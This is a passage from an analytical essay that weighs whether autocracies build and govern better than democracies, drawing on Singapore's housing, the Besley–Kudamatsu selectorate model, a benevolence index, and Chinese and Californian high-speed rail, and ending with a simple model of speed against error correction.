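| **Bold** | Britain under Clement Attlee; Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew | Romania under Nicolae Ceaușescu in the 1980s |
| **Cautious** | Switzerland | Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko |

Governments have combined care for citizens with bold action, shown one without the other, and lacked both. Attlee's government opened the National Health Service in 1948, when Britain was deep in debt and still rationing food. Lee's government moved most Singaporeans into new public flats. Ceaușescu exported food to pay off Romania's whole foreign debt while Romanians queued for rations, and he demolished a large part of old Bucharest to make room for a palace. The Swiss constitution has called for maternity insurance since 1945, but voters rejected one scheme after another,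 and paid leave began only in 2005. Mobutu let most of his country's roads fall apart.

These entries are judgements about results, because nobody can observe a government's motives directly. They show that neither trait logically requires the other, but not what happens to one trait when a country deliberately changes the other. Some drivers are both fast and safe, but abolishing speed limits could still increase road deaths.

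### What veto points protect

A veto point is a person or body whose refusal can block or delay a policy, such as a court, a second chamber of parliament or a coalition partner. Suppose a planned railway runs through a village, and the villagers can go to court and may hold up the line for years. Taking away that right would let work start immediately, but the villagers would also lose their best means of making the government pay for their houses.

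A kind ruler may compensate people harmed by a new railway, but they have to rely on him to stay kind. Yang describes this as a problem of credible commitment, in which people with unchecked power cannot convincingly promise not to use it. An autocrat who offers compensation next year can change his mind once the track is laid. Because no court can stop him, he can build quickly, but his promise is also unreliable. This is the main reason to doubt the causal claim.

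Singapore's government built much of its housing on land it had acquired compulsorily under a 1966 law. From 1973 it could pay owners well below the current market value, and it did not return to paying full market value until 2007. By 1985 it owned about three-quarters of the country's land, up from less than half in 1960. Cheap land made cheap flats possible, and many families gained because landowners had so little power to object.

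Vetoes don't always protect the weak. Landlords in the Philippines and Pakistan used theirs to block land reform, and a government that overcame them could have been both bolder and kinder. A country can also have few vetoes and still hold elections. Attlee's majority in the House of Commons could pass almost any law, yet voters removed his government in 1951. The danger is greatest when a country gives up both vetoes and elections, because the people a project harms then have no way to make the ruler consider them.

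### Singapore's record

Singapore is the best counterexample to this argument, since its government faced few vetoes and still looked after most citizens for decades. The Housing and Development Board (HDB), which builds the country's public flats, completed 53,777 homes between 1960 and 1965 and 130,981 between 1976 and 1980, according to its *Key Statistics* (2025). In March 2025, 76 per cent of residents lived in HDB flats. Most of them own their homes, though only on 99-year leases. SingStat's *Report on the General Household Survey 2025* puts home ownership at 91.2 per cent of households, up from 87.9 per cent in 2020.

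Compulsory saving helped to pay for this. The Central Provident Fund, which the British colonial government set up in 1955, takes part of every wage and holds it in the worker's own account, mainly for retirement. According to Home & Decor's *Spotlight on Singapore’s unique housing landscape*, the government began letting workers spend these savings on flats in 1968. Combined contributions from workers and employers reached 50 per cent of wages in 1984, a burden that few elected governments would dare to impose. The government cut the employers' share two years later, during a recession. Since 1984 workers have also had to save for hospital bills. Infant mortality fell from about 35 deaths per 1,000 births in 1960 to about 7 in 1990.

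But the government always faced some public pressure. It held regular elections, which the opposition could contest though not on equal terms, and it adjusted housing policy in response to them. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 left the board with thousands of unsold flats, so it cut building sharply, from 157,919 homes in 1996–2000 to 23,519 in 2006–10. Prices rose, and at the 2011 election the ruling People's Action Party won 60 per cent of the vote, its lowest share since independence. The party kept power, but the result evidently worried the government, which replaced its housing minister and expanded the building programme. The board completed 96,991 homes in 2011–15, though some were already under construction before the vote, because a block of flats takes three or four years to build.

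The party presents housing as part of a bargain with citizens. *Disappointing that Mr Leong says Singaporeans living in HDB flats are “condemned”* (2025), an article in its magazine Petir, calls home ownership "a cornerstone of Singapore’s social compact". A defender of insulated rule can argue that any autocracy that needs public support will make a similar bargain. Yang thinks China's leaders have partly solved their commitment problem this way, by giving citizens a stake in the regime's survival. In 2015 nearly 90 per cent of city dwellers in China owned property, whose value depends on growth and public order. Yang has no direct evidence that owning a flat makes Chinese citizens more loyal, but cites research from the United States and Israel in which owning assets affected people's political views.

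Support from insiders matters too. The political scientist Beatriz Magaloni argues in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that regular multiparty elections give a ruling party more bargaining power against the dictator, even when the party always wins them.

In all these replies, the ruler still depends on people who can hurt him. The replies suggest that a weaker kind of accountability can sometimes replace free elections, but they don't show that a ruler stays benevolent when nobody can hold him to account.

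### When insiders can dismiss the leader

*Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu, 2007) offers a theory of when this substitute is good enough. It uses the term "selectorate" for the people who keep a leader in power and can replace him. These might be the politburo in a one-party state or the senior generals in a military regime.

In their model a country has two groups of citizens, and the leader belongs to the ruling group. He makes two decisions in each of two periods. One affects everybody, such as whether to give the railway contract to the best builder or to one who pays him a bribe. The other divides public revenue between the two groups, and he always favours his own. Some leaders are honest and never take the bribe. After the first period the selectorate, whose members also come from the ruling group, can dismiss him, but doing so opens a contest for power that the other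 group may win. The selectorate will dismiss a leader who has made the wrong decision if:

(1 − *Γ*)*τ* < *πΔ*

Here *Γ* is the chance that the ruling group keeps power after dismissing him, and *τ* is what its members would lose if the other group controlled the revenue. On the right, *π* is the chance that a new leader is honest, and *Δ* is what everyone gains from a right decision. The selectorate therefore weighs the risk of losing power against the chance of a better leader.

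Suppose *Δ* is 10, *π* is 0.5 and *τ* is 20. A new leader is then worth 5 to each member of the ruling group. If the group has a 90 per cent chance of keeping power after a dismissal, each member's expected loss from dismissing the leader is only 2, so the selectorate would dismiss a corrupt one. The leader expects this and turns down all but the largest bribes. If the chance is 60 per cent, the expected loss is 8, so the selectorate keeps the leader whatever he does, and a dishonest leader takes the bribe. Autocracy therefore works in this model when the ruling group is secure enough for the selectorate to dismiss a corrupt leader.

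In the model, neither democracy nor autocracy is always better. Democracy does best when citizens care more about the common decision than about how revenue is divided, because voters from both groups will then reward a good leader. When the division of revenue matters more, people vote for their own side whatever the leader has done, so governing well wins him fewer votes. An autocracy with a secure selectorate can do better than such a polarised democracy. Outcomes are worst in an autocracy where nobody dares to dismiss the leader.

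This comparison covers only the decision that affects everyone, and Besley and Kudamatsu acknowledge that people might rank the systems differently if they also considered who gets the revenue. In the successful autocracy, the ruling group keeps most of it, and the other group has no prospect of a turn in power. Such a government may build excellent railways while caring about only part of its population.

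The leader must also be unable to bribe or intimidate the selectorate. Bribery is cheaper when the selectorate is small, so a large party committee should restrain a leader better than three generals would. A comfortable retirement also helps because a leader with less to fear from losing office has less reason to use force to keep it.

Besley and Kudamatsu tested the theory on regimes that had kept the same political rules for at least five years. They counted an autocracy as an economic success if its growth was in the top fifth of all regimes, including democracies. Thirty-five autocracies qualified, and 21 of them passed further tests, including one that they weren't just recovering from a slump. Successful autocracies had a 13 per cent chance of changing leader in any given year, compared with 7 per cent for other autocracies and 26 per cent for democracies. Besley and Kudamatsu note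 that this correlation doesn't establish that the threat of dismissal caused the growth.

They found no such link between changes of leader and success in health or education. They attribute this to the selectorate's ability to pay for private doctors and schools. They had data on fewer regimes for these outcomes, which may have hidden a link. But if the explanation is right, the selectorate will tolerate a leader who neglects clinics its members never use, even though it will punish one who ruins the economy they live off.

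Lee's Singapore has a similar record in their data. It grew 5.8 per cent a year, which puts it among the economic successes, but it misses the top fifth for both life expectancy and primary schooling once they adjust for income. Singaporeans were healthy by world standards, but the adjustment compares them with people in equally rich countries.

### What insiders punish leaders for

Romania is the best evidence for the theory. When the party leader Gheorghe Gheorghiu-Dej died in 1965, the politburo chose Ceaușescu to succeed him and kept its hold on power. Between 1948 and 1977 the country was in the top fifth for growth, life expectancy and schooling. Ceaușescu then made his wife the second most powerful figure in the party and groomed his son to take over, and nobody could restrain him any longer. The disastrous policies of the 1980s followed. Romania had no free elections in either period,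 so this suggests that a bold autocracy can stop serving its citizens without any formal change in the system.

President Ahmed Sékou Touré ruled Guinea from 1958 until his death in March 1984, while income per person fell by about 0.7 per cent a year. His party's leaders were supposed to choose his successor, but army officers overthrew them about a week after he died. The party's leaders had probably been right to think that their own positions depended on his.

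China fits the theory, but in a way that should worry its citizens, because the insiders who held leaders responsible for the economy also punished them for being too gentle with the public. Since Mao's death the politburo has dismissed or eased out leaders who disappointed it. Hu Yaobang lost his post partly because colleagues disliked his economic policies and partly because he had tolerated student protests. The politburo removed Zhao Ziyang for similar reasons in May 1989, and the army crushed the protests soon afterwards.

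Spain doesn't fit the pattern at all. It ties with Romania for the top score in Besley and Kudamatsu's list of successful autocracies, yet they found no group that could dismiss Francisco Franco, who had the legal right to name his own successor. In 1957, after strikes and student protests, he appointed technocrats as economic ministers and accepted their plan to open up the economy, although it went against his beliefs. Besley and Kudamatsu suggest that the protests may have had the same effect as an election, or that Franco was simply a good policy-maker, as their model defines the term.

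### An index of long-term benevolence

Growth rates vary widely among autocracies, and a natural explanation is that rulers who care about their citizens produce growth miracles while kleptocrats produce economic ruin. Millemaci and colleagues reasoned that, if so, the autocracies with growth miracles should also have unusually good schools, health care and public services, because a ruler who wanted growth only for his own benefit would have less reason to provide these.

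They tested this with ratings from V-Dem, a project in which experts answer standard questions about the politics of each country. The six ratings they chose measure how far:

- leaders give reasoned public justifications before important policy changes;
- leaders justify those changes by the common good;
- leaders acknowledge and respect counterarguments;
- social and infrastructure spending goes to public goods and not to favoured groups;
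- everyone gets a good basic education;
- everyone gets good basic health care.

Millemaci and colleagues averaged these ratings by decade from 1960 to 2019 for more than 100 countries, then combined them into one index by principal component analysis. This method puts all six ratings on the same scale and finds the weighted sum that captures as much of their variation as possible. The weights are nearly equal, between 0.39 and 0.43, and the index captures 67 per cent of the variation. A country one standard deviation above average on every rating would score about 2.4. In the 2010s Norway had the highest score, 4.46, and Syria the lowest, −3.92.

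Democracies scored higher in every decade. After Millemaci and colleagues controlled for geography, religion, colonial history and population density, the advantage ranged from about 0.9 standard deviations in the 2000s to 1.6 in the 1960s. They report an advantage of more than 0.85 in every decade, enough to move a country from the middle of the ranking to above about 80 per cent of the others. But the advantage was below 0.85 in two decades when they used LASSO, a statistical method that selects the controls automatically: 0.74 in the 1990s and 0.81 in the 2000s.

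Millemaci and colleagues also used two instruments, to allow for the possibility that benevolent societies tend to become democratic. One was the share of a country's farmland that suits irrigation, which tends to be higher in autocracies. The other was how long its people's ancestors lived under the medieval Church, whose marriage rules may have weakened clans and encouraged participation in government. These estimates were mostly larger, but they treat them cautiously because irrigation and religion could affect schools and health care other than through democracy.

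The comparison of whole distributions matters more for the question of the kind autocrat. Let *F*<sub>D</sub>(*x*) be the share of democracies that score *x* or less on the index, and *F*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) the same share for autocracies. Millemaci and colleagues found that:

*F*<sub>D</sub>(*x*) ≤ *F*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) for every *x*, and *F*<sub>D</sub>(*x*) < *F*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) for some *x*

Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. It means that for any level of benevolence, the share of countries above it is at least as large among democracies as among autocracies. Very fast growth, by contrast, is more common under autocracy, so a person who likes risk could prefer autocracy for its chance of an economic miracle. That argument doesn't apply to benevolence, because autocracy offers no better chance of an exceptionally high score.

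Singapore was the only autocracy among the twenty highest scorers of the 2010s, and it came twentieth with 2.64, just behind Canada. Nineteen of the twenty lowest scorers were autocracies, and some of them reported fast growth: 6.3 per cent a year in Turkmenistan, 5.4 per cent in Bangladesh and 5.2 per cent in Cambodia. Millemaci and colleagues conclude that fast growth under autocracy probably comes from rulers' self-interest, as in Olson's theory of the stationary bandit, rather than from unusual kindness.

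### What the index may be measuring

Three of the six ratings concern public argument, and democracies may score well on them almost by definition. A minister facing a parliamentary opposition has to answer objections in public. An autocrat who listened carefully to experts in private and then built excellent schools would get little credit for listening. Millemaci and colleagues point out that these three ratings vary a good deal among autocracies, so they measure more than whether a country is a democracy.

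To deal with the objection, they rebuilt the index from the other three ratings, on public spending, education and health care. Democracies still dominated, so the main result doesn't depend on counting debate as benevolence. When a country's score on the full index rose by one point, public investment tended to rise by about half a percentage point of GDP in the next five years. The three-rating version did not predict investment, perhaps because governments that argue in public also plan better. There is therefore less evidence that this version, which best avoids circularity, measures long-term planning.

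The inference about self-interest is another difficulty. Suppose three democracies score 6, 7 and 8 for benevolence and three autocracies score 1, 3 and 5. The democracies stochastically dominate, but benevolence varies twice as much among the autocracies, and the autocracy that scores 5 might grow faster than the one that scores 1 because it is more benevolent. Stochastic dominance rules out the idea that successful autocrats were kinder than elected leaders, but not that they were kinder than other autocrats. Testing that would mean comparing benevolence with growth among autocracies, and Millemaci and colleagues deliberately left the relationship between the two for later work. The low scores of Turkmenistan and Cambodia favour their conclusion, but a few countries can't settle it, especially when autocracies exaggerate their growth.

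Expert ratings can also differ from what happens to people. Paraguay under the dictator Alfredo Stroessner has three of the five lowest scores on the index since 1960. Yet Besley and Kudamatsu list it among the autocracies that did best on life expectancy for their income and, from 1967, on primary schooling too. The ratings and the list could both be right, since a country can enrol most of its children while only a few get a good education. But the experts may also have marked down health and schooling because they knew how brutal the regime was.

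The broader conclusion also depends on the measure. Besley and Kudamatsu found that life expectancy and school enrolment, adjusted for income, varied more among autocracies than among democracies. In Millemaci and colleagues' data, equality in education and health care varied about as much in both groups. So an autocracy may have a better chance of exceptional results in basic health and schooling than one would infer from their index, though these results need not reach everyone equally.

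More fundamentally, the index measures what governments do and cannot establish their motives. An elected politician who cares only about winning may fund clinics to stay in office, so democracies could score well because voters force selfish politicians to act as if they were benevolent. This would weaken the study as evidence about leaders' characters but strengthen the case for elections, since good results would not depend on finding kind leaders.

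### When self-interest is enough

Passengers have no reason to mind a ruler's selfishness if he builds the same railway a kind ruler would. In a hypothetical model, a ruler approves a project whenever *aW* + *R* is above zero, where *W* is what citizens gain, *R* is what the ruler gains personally, and *a* is the weight he gives to citizens' welfare.

| Project | *W* | *R* | Selfish ruler (*a* = 0) | Slightly benevolent (*a* = 0.1) | More benevolent (*a* = 0.3) |
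|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway to the port | 100 | 10 | Builds | Builds | Builds |
| Clinics in a poor district | 40 | −2 | Refuses | Builds | Builds |
| Victory monument | −30 | 8 | Builds | Builds | Refuses |

All three rulers build the railway, so a historian could not tell them apart from the railways alone. The selfish ruler doesn't build the clinics, because they benefit people he doesn't need, and a slightly benevolent ruler still builds the monument. Elections change *R*, the ruler's private gain, rather than *a*, how much he cares about citizens. If building the monument would lose a politician votes worth 10, *R* falls from 8 to −2, and even the most selfish politician refuses to build it.

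An autocrat's *R* can also follow citizens' welfare, though often only for some citizens or for a limited time. Yang cites Jaya Wen (2022), who found that Chinese state-owned companies became more likely to hire Uyghur men after violent incidents involving Uyghurs. The men gained wages, but the jobs may also have worked as a threat, because an employer can dismiss anyone who joins a protest. A government that creates jobs to keep people quiet has less reason to continue once they are quiet, or once surveillance becomes cheaper than wages.

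Self-interest may also lead a government to treat its citizens worse when growth slows. Yang argues that China's leaders relied on economic opportunity to win support, and that they may return to coercion if they can no longer satisfy the hopes they raised. Citizens would then learn how much their earlier good treatment had depended on its usefulness to the party. Citizens in a democracy face a similar risk, since elected politicians neglect people who don't vote, but those people can start voting.

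Caring for citizens is not enough to serve them well. Mao may have sincerely believed that the Great Leap Forward would enrich the peasants, but it starved many of them. A ruler who is certain he acts for the people may even be harder to stop, because he can regard every objection as selfish.

### Copying the boldness alone

The practical claim is stronger than the causal one, because any parliament could pass many of the policies that people admire in bold autocracies. Australia has required employers to pay into workers' pension accounts since 1992, and its governments raised the rate from 3 per cent of wages to 12 per cent by 2025, through several changes of party. Vienna's elected city council built more than 60,000 flats in the 1920s and early 1930s, when Austria was poor and politically divided.

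South Korea built a high-speed railway as a democracy. Work on the line from Seoul towards Busan began in 1992, five years after the country returned to free presidential elections, and the first trains ran in 2004 under the fourth president to hold office during construction. The cost more than doubled and the Asian financial crisis struck halfway through, but voters did not stop the project. A poorer democracy might have found it harder, because South Korea had engineers and experienced ministries that its dictators had built up. But those institutions kept working under elected governments.

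Bold policies are harder for other countries to copy when they depend on overriding people who object. Australia adopted compulsory saving without weakening its courts, but a democracy with strong property rights can't take land at a fraction of its value. If it wants flats as cheap as Singapore's, its taxpayers will have to pay landowners the full value of their land.

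## What speed gains and what it puts at risk

Landowners who can insist on full compensation can usually delay the work while they argue about it. Premise 5 of the case for insulated rule is that rulers who can override such people will gain more from speed than they lose through mistakes. Railways are a good test of this premise because their builders record start dates, costs and passenger numbers.

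### How veto points slow a project

The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy gets harder to change as more people have to agree and as their aims move further apart. A minister who decides alone can pick any railway route she prefers to no railway. If a senate and a city council must also agree, only routes that all three prefer to no railway can go ahead, and there may be no such route.

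Needing approval from many bodies delays a project even when none of them objects. The California High-Speed Rail Authority's *2026 Revised Draft Business Plan* (2026) counts about 80 bodies with approval or permit rights over the 119 miles now under construction on its line between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Suppose each body independently has a 95 per cent chance of finishing its part on time. The chance that all 80 do so is 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2 per cent. If each is 99 per cent reliable, the chance is still only 45 per cent. Builders can often work around a missing permit for a while, but the line can't open until every section is built.

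A body whose consent is required can also demand something in return. Suppose a railway would bring a net gain of $100 million, and each of five cities along the route can block it. If each city insists on a station that costs $25 million more than it is worth, the extra cost is $125 million and the line is no longer worth building, even though all five cities wanted it.

### Engineers and lawyers

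In *Breakneck* (2025), Dan Wang, who worked as a technology analyst in China for six years, calls China an engineering state and America a lawyerly society, and attributes the difference to the training of their elites. Wang notes in *Empire of Engineers* (2025), an excerpt from the book, that by 2002 all nine members of China's top leadership committee had trained as engineers. Since 1980 the country has built highways twice the length of the American system and a high-speed rail network 20 times as extensive as Japan's. In Wang's view, American lawyers are good at blocking things, both good and bad.

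Wang also thinks a government can be too efficient when citizens have no say, and cites the one-child policy and zero-Covid. He denies that the Communist Party is a technocracy that plans far ahead. Its leaders set off a long housing slump when they cracked down on indebted property developers in 2021. Wang wants Americans to recover the ability to build, and Chinese people to gain the legal power to refuse the state's plans for them.

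Sisson (2026), in *How China Builds*, a review for the IMF's magazine, praises Wang's eye for successes and failures but complains that he only hints at how each country's philosophy of government leads to its results. Gill (2025), in *Engineering China's future*, is glad that Wang's book moves quickly from stereotypes to observation. Gill points to Guizhou, a poor province Wang cycled across, which has astonishing bridges and roads along with shocking local debts.

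Sisson's complaint points to the main weakness of the thesis, that professions explain less than rules do. Americans built the Hoover Dam between 1931 and 1936 under Herbert Hoover, an engineer, and then Franklin Roosevelt, a lawyer, and the change of president did not slow the work. They went on building quickly until the 1960s. The interstate highways displaced more than a million people, many of them from Black neighbourhoods that had little power to object. Partly in reaction, federal and Californian laws of 1970 required officials to study a project's environmental effects, and courts let citizens sue when the study was inadequate. The United States had elections before and after 1970, so elections can't explain why construction slowed.

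### Two railways since 2008

China opened its first fully high-speed line, from Beijing to Tianjin, in August 2008. Three months later Californians voted to borrow $9.95 billion, mostly for their own line.

| | China | California |
|---|---|---|
| High-speed line in service at the end of 2025 | 50,400 km | None |
| Cost per km | $17–21 million (2019 estimate) | About $130 million, Merced to Bakersfield (2026 estimate) |
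| Recent progress | 2,862 km opened in 2025 | 81 miles (130 km) of trackbed ready for rails by May 2026 |

The Chinese lengths come from Xinhua's *China's railway mileage tops 165,000 km* (2026) and the Henan government's *High-speed rail's rapid rise rolls on* (2026). China has about 36 times as many people as California, so a Californian network of the same length per person would be about 1,400 km. The full Californian route would be about 800 km.

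The cost figures exaggerate the difference, because the Californian estimate is in later dollars and American wages are higher. Construction Management's *Why China can build high speed rail so cheaply* gives more comparable World Bank figures from 2014: $17–21 million per km in China, $25–39 million in Europe and about $56 million in California. The gap in cost between California and Europe was larger than the gap between Europe and China, so something other than elections was making Californian railways expensive.

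Sources disagree on the original cost of California's high-speed rail line. Lost Coast Outpost's *California High-Speed Rail Fails to Accomplish Most of Its Legislative Goals* (2026) says voters approved a $33 billion plan with trains running by 2020. The California Senate Transportation Committee's *Review of the California High-Speed Rail Authority 2026 Draft Business Plan* (2026) cites an official estimate of $45 billion. By 2012 the estimate was $68 billion. In 2026 the authority put the cost at $126 billion if it saves money through measures such as sharing existing tracks, while Railway Age's *CHSRA Issues Draft 2026 Business Plan* reports $231 billion for the full 494-mile line. The authority now expects to run the first trains, between Merced and Bakersfield, in 2032 or 2033 and to finish the line around 2040.

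The Senate committee's history shows how elections contributed. Planners first meant to start from Los Angeles, switched in 2016 to a line from San Francisco, and switched again in 2019, when a new governor, Gavin Newsom, told them to concentrate on the Central Valley. Donald Trump's first administration tried to take back $929 million in federal money, Joe Biden's restored it and added $3.3 billion, and Trump's second cancelled the roughly $4.2 billion the state had not yet spent. A builder who can't tell whether money will arrive next year can't place large orders at a good price. The case for insulated rule is right that elections can disrupt long-term investments like this one.

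Local resistance has continued. In 2025 Ian Choudri, the authority's chief executive, asked for laws to speed up court cases, environmental reviews and negotiations with utility companies. A CalMatters article in Lost Coast Outpost reports that only one of his essential proposals had passed by September 2026. Eleven mayors fought another, which would have given the railway some of the tax revenue from land near the line, because their cities needed the money for roads and social services. Choudri resigned in October, according to Scripps News' *Head of California high-speed rail agency resigns amid travel expenses scandal* (2026). That month, 18 years after the vote, the board approved further environmental documents (Welk, *Special Report*, 2026).

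Yet this resistance has not stopped the project. The authority expects the Merced–Bakersfield line to cost $35.7 billion and produce $14.3 billion in benefits. The sums aren't strictly comparable, because the authority discounts the benefits to today's values. It also hopes that the first line will lead to more useful ones. Still, a government that nobody could veto might have cancelled or moved the line years ago. People who can veto changes can protect a doubtful project already under way as easily as they can block a good one, so veto points don't guarantee that mistakes get corrected.

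### How China built so quickly

Lawrence, Bullock and Liu (2019), in the World Bank book *China's High-Speed Rail Development*, attribute the low costs to several factors besides cheap labour. Engineers reused standard designs, and builders standardised the casting and laying of viaduct beams (World Bank 2014). A steady flow of orders let suppliers spread the cost of machinery over many lines. Project managers had clear authority, usually stayed until the line was finished, and earned part of their pay through performance.

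An elected government could copy most of this, but Lawrence and colleagues suspect that one advantage is specific to China's political system: once the leadership approves a railway plan, it rarely changes. California's record shows why that stability saves money. But it is dangerous if the forecasts behind the plan prove wrong.

China also saved time in ways that hurt some people. AFP's *China's high-speed rail network passes 50,000km mark* (2025) reports that some people lost their homes to a new line in Shaanxi province, where the authorities promised each household 5,000 yuan ($700) for relocation, perhaps in addition to payment for the buildings. Passengers have faced risks too. In 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people, and the government's own inquiry blamed badly designed signalling equipment that officials had approved without proper checks.

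### Whether the investments paid

Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2016), in *Does infrastructure investment lead to economic growth or economic fragility?*, tested China's reputation against 74 road and 21 conventional rail projects built there between 1984 and 2008. They took forecasts and results from World Bank and Asian Development Bank files. They then compared costs with those of 806 projects in rich democracies, and building times with those of 195 such projects.

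| | China | Rich democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from decision to completion | 4.3 years | 6.9 years |
| Average schedule overrun | 5.9% | 42.7% |
| Average cost overrun | 30.6% | No significant difference from China |

China built faster but was no better at keeping to a budget. Opening a road 2.6 years earlier adds about 9 per cent to thirty years of benefits. Errors in choosing what to build were much larger. Traffic was below forecast on 65 per cent of the Chinese routes, by an average of 41 per cent, and above forecast on the rest, by an average of 61 per cent. The overall shortfall was only 5 per cent, but an empty road in Yunnan does not relieve congestion near Beijing.

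Planners typically expected benefits of 1.4 to 1.5 times the cost. If a project with an expected ratio of 1.45 has the average cost overrun but traffic matches the forecast, the ratio falls to 1.11, and the project is still worthwhile. If traffic is also 41 per cent lower and benefits fall in proportion, the ratio is 0.65 and the country has lost money. The Yuanjiang–Mohei expressway in Yunnan collected about a quarter of the revenue its planners had expected, because traffic was 49 per cent below forecast and tolls were 53 per cent below.

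Ansar and colleagues concluded that other countries should avoid China's model, and predicted a national financial crisis unless China changed course. Their evidence is better on individual projects than on the whole economy. They count congested routes as failures alongside empty ones, although a crowded road may have been an excellent investment that was built too narrow. They had no matching traffic data for the democracies, where forecasters also exaggerate, so they can't show that China chooses worse projects. Ten years later, local debt and the property slump are slowing growth, but the sudden crisis they predicted has not come.

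Their sample also leaves out high-speed rail, where Lawrence and colleagues find better results. They estimate that the 2015 network earns an economic return of 8 per cent a year, counting time saved by passengers, lower running costs, fewer accidents and less pollution. The World Bank (2019) calls this well above the usual cost of capital for such projects. The financial return, which counts only money, was 6 per cent, about what the railway company paid to borrow.

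Whether 8 per cent is good depends on what else the country could have done with the money. The Asian Development Bank had required 10 per cent from the Yunnan expressway, and by that standard the high-speed network would fail. The 8 per cent is also an average across lines that differ widely. The fastest lines, with more than 40 million passengers a year, can cover their running costs and their debts. Many slower lines carry 10 to 15 million and can barely cover the cost of running the trains. The World Bank also had an interest in how the network was judged, since it had lent money for some 2,600 km of it.

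The 2015 network linked China's biggest cities. China has doubled its high-speed mileage since 2017, and Lawrence and colleagues observe that planners had by then turned from relieving crowded routes to connecting more regions. Those newer lines probably earn less. Officials in Beijing seem to have shared this concern, because in 2021 they told planners not to add a parallel high-speed line where the existing one was running below 80 per cent of capacity. The early lines were probably a good long-term investment, but the later ones may not be as good.

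### Clean energy and surplus factories

China's speed has probably helped other countries most in clean energy. According to Wang, China has almost as much solar and wind capacity as the rest of the world combined. The government planned to reach 1,200 gigawatts by 2030 and did so in 2024. Chinese factories helped cut the price of solar panels by about 90 per cent during the 2010s, which made solar power affordable in countries that had contributed nothing to the investment.

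China built wind farms faster than it built the grid to serve them. In 2016 its wind farms had to waste about 17 per cent of the electricity they could have produced, and those in Gansu province 43 per cent, because there was no way to deliver it or no one to buy it. New power lines later brought the national figure below 5 per cent. Some of the capacity that looked wasted had therefore just been built early, and an observer in 2016 could easily have mistaken a sound investment for a bad one.

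The surplus of factories is harder to excuse. By 2024 China's solar factories could make roughly twice as many panels as the world was installing. Prices collapsed, and the largest Chinese manufacturers lost billions of yuan and cut about a third of their jobs. Gill also lists steel, cars and aluminium as industries with excess production, and doubts that provincial governments will cut back voluntarily. A province that lets its solar factory close loses jobs and tax revenue, while the benefit of higher prices goes mainly to factories elsewhere. The central government has campaigned against this kind of competition since 2025, but it had encouraged much of the investment in these factories.

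How good the result looks depends on whose welfare counts. Chinese overcapacity has helped families in Pakistan who put cheap panels on their roofs, and anyone protected by lower emissions. Chinese workers who lost their jobs, and savers whose banks lent to failed factories, have borne part of the losses. Anyone who claims that insulated rulers serve *their* citizens better can't count all the foreign gains and ignore these domestic losses. Building quickly doesn't always help the climate either. In 2024 China also began building about 94 gigawatts of coal-fired power stations, the most in nearly a decade.

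### Democracies that built fast

Democracies can move as fast as autocracies, as France did with nuclear power. In March 1974, five months after Arab producers cut oil supplies, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a huge programme of reactors without a parliamentary vote. The state electricity company ordered the reactors in batches of the same design. By 1990 nuclear power supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity, up from less than a tenth.

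French voters could still influence the nuclear programme. After fierce protests at Plogoff in Brittany, François Mitterrand promised to drop the reactors planned there, and he did so after winning the presidency in 1981. Arnulf Grubler (2010) estimated that the programme's cost per unit of capacity more than tripled between the first reactors and the last, though later figures from state auditors suggest a smaller rise. In 2007, builders started a new reactor at Flamanville, planning to finish in five years for €3.3 billion. It joined the grid in December 2024 at a cost of about €13 billion. France was a democracy throughout, but by 2007 its engineers had not started a reactor for more than fifteen years, and they were building an unfamiliar design.

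Spain is the closest comparison with China's railways. It has nearly 4,000 km of high-speed line, or about 80 km per million people against China's 36, and its building costs are among the lowest in Europe. Madrid extended its metro by about 56 km between 1995 and 1999. The regional president, Alberto Ruiz-Gallardón, had promised the extension in his election campaign and wanted to open it before the next election, which acted as a deadline. His engineers kept the stations simple and ran several tunnelling machines at once. Even a longer project can give voters something to use if it opens in stages, as Spain's line to Barcelona did, reaching Lleida in 2003 and Barcelona in 2008.

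Spain also shows that democracies can build the wrong things quickly. Ofelia Betancor and Gerard Llobet (2015) studied its main high-speed rail routes and found that none would repay its cost, even counting both fares and benefits to society. Every region wanted a line, and governments of both main parties kept promising more. Voters could have stopped this, but most liked high-speed rail.

The United States can build quickly too. In 2008, the year of California's vote, Texas regulators chose routes for about 3,600 miles of power lines to bring wind energy to the cities. Companies finished them by early 2014 for about $7 billion. Power lines are easier to build than railways, but Texas also settled in advance who would pay and gave one state commission the authority to approve the routes.

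In the fast programmes in China, France, Madrid and Texas, a capable body always had clear authority and enough money to finish. Autocrats have the advantage of being able to set up such a body without anyone else's approval, but many never do, as with Mobutu, whose roads decayed.

### A model of speed and correction

A simple model helps to show when speed is worth its risks. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a policy is right with probability *p*. It starts after a delay of *d* years and, if right, yields 1 a year until the end of a horizon of *H* years. If wrong, it costs *c* a year for the *T* years it takes the government to stop it. Its expected value is:

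*p*(*H* − *d*) − (1 − *p*)*cT*

Let *H* be 30 and *c* be 2. A fast system starts after one year but takes 20 years to stop a mistake. A slow system takes six years to start but only four to stop a mistake. The last two rows combine the delays differently.

| System | Value if *p* = 0.7 | Value if *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast start, slow correction (*d* = 1, *T* = 20) | 8.3 | 25.55 |
| Slow start, fast correction (*d* = 6, *T* = 4) | 14.4 | 22.4 |
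| Fast start, fast correction (*d* = 1, *T* = 4) | 17.9 | 27.15 |
| Slow start, slow correction (*d* = 6, *T* = 20) | 4.8 | 20.8 |

The fast and slow systems in the first two rows have equal value when *p* is about 0.865, so the case for speed requires a ruler who is right almost seven times out of eight. Decisions about large projects may be right much less often. Ansar and colleagues cite their earlier study of 245 large dams, in which nearly half never recovered their cost. If *p* is 0.5, the fast system loses 5.5 on average and the slow one gains 8.

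But that threshold depends heavily on how much harm a mistake does. If *c* is 0.5 instead of 2, the fast system does better whenever *p* is above about 0.62. An underused railway may be one of these milder mistakes, because most of the money is spent before it opens and the trains still carry some passengers. A farming policy that causes a famine is much worse, and no plausible gain in speed would make up for leaving it in place for 20 years.

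The third row beats both of the original systems at any value of *p* between 0 and 1. Starting quickly and stopping quickly are different abilities, and a government can have both. For example, it can let one agency issue every permit while leaving auditors and newspapers free to report that the tunnel is over budget. California's railway looks more like the fourth row. Advocates of insulated rule usually compare the first row with the fourth, which makes autocracy look better than it would against a well-organised democracy.

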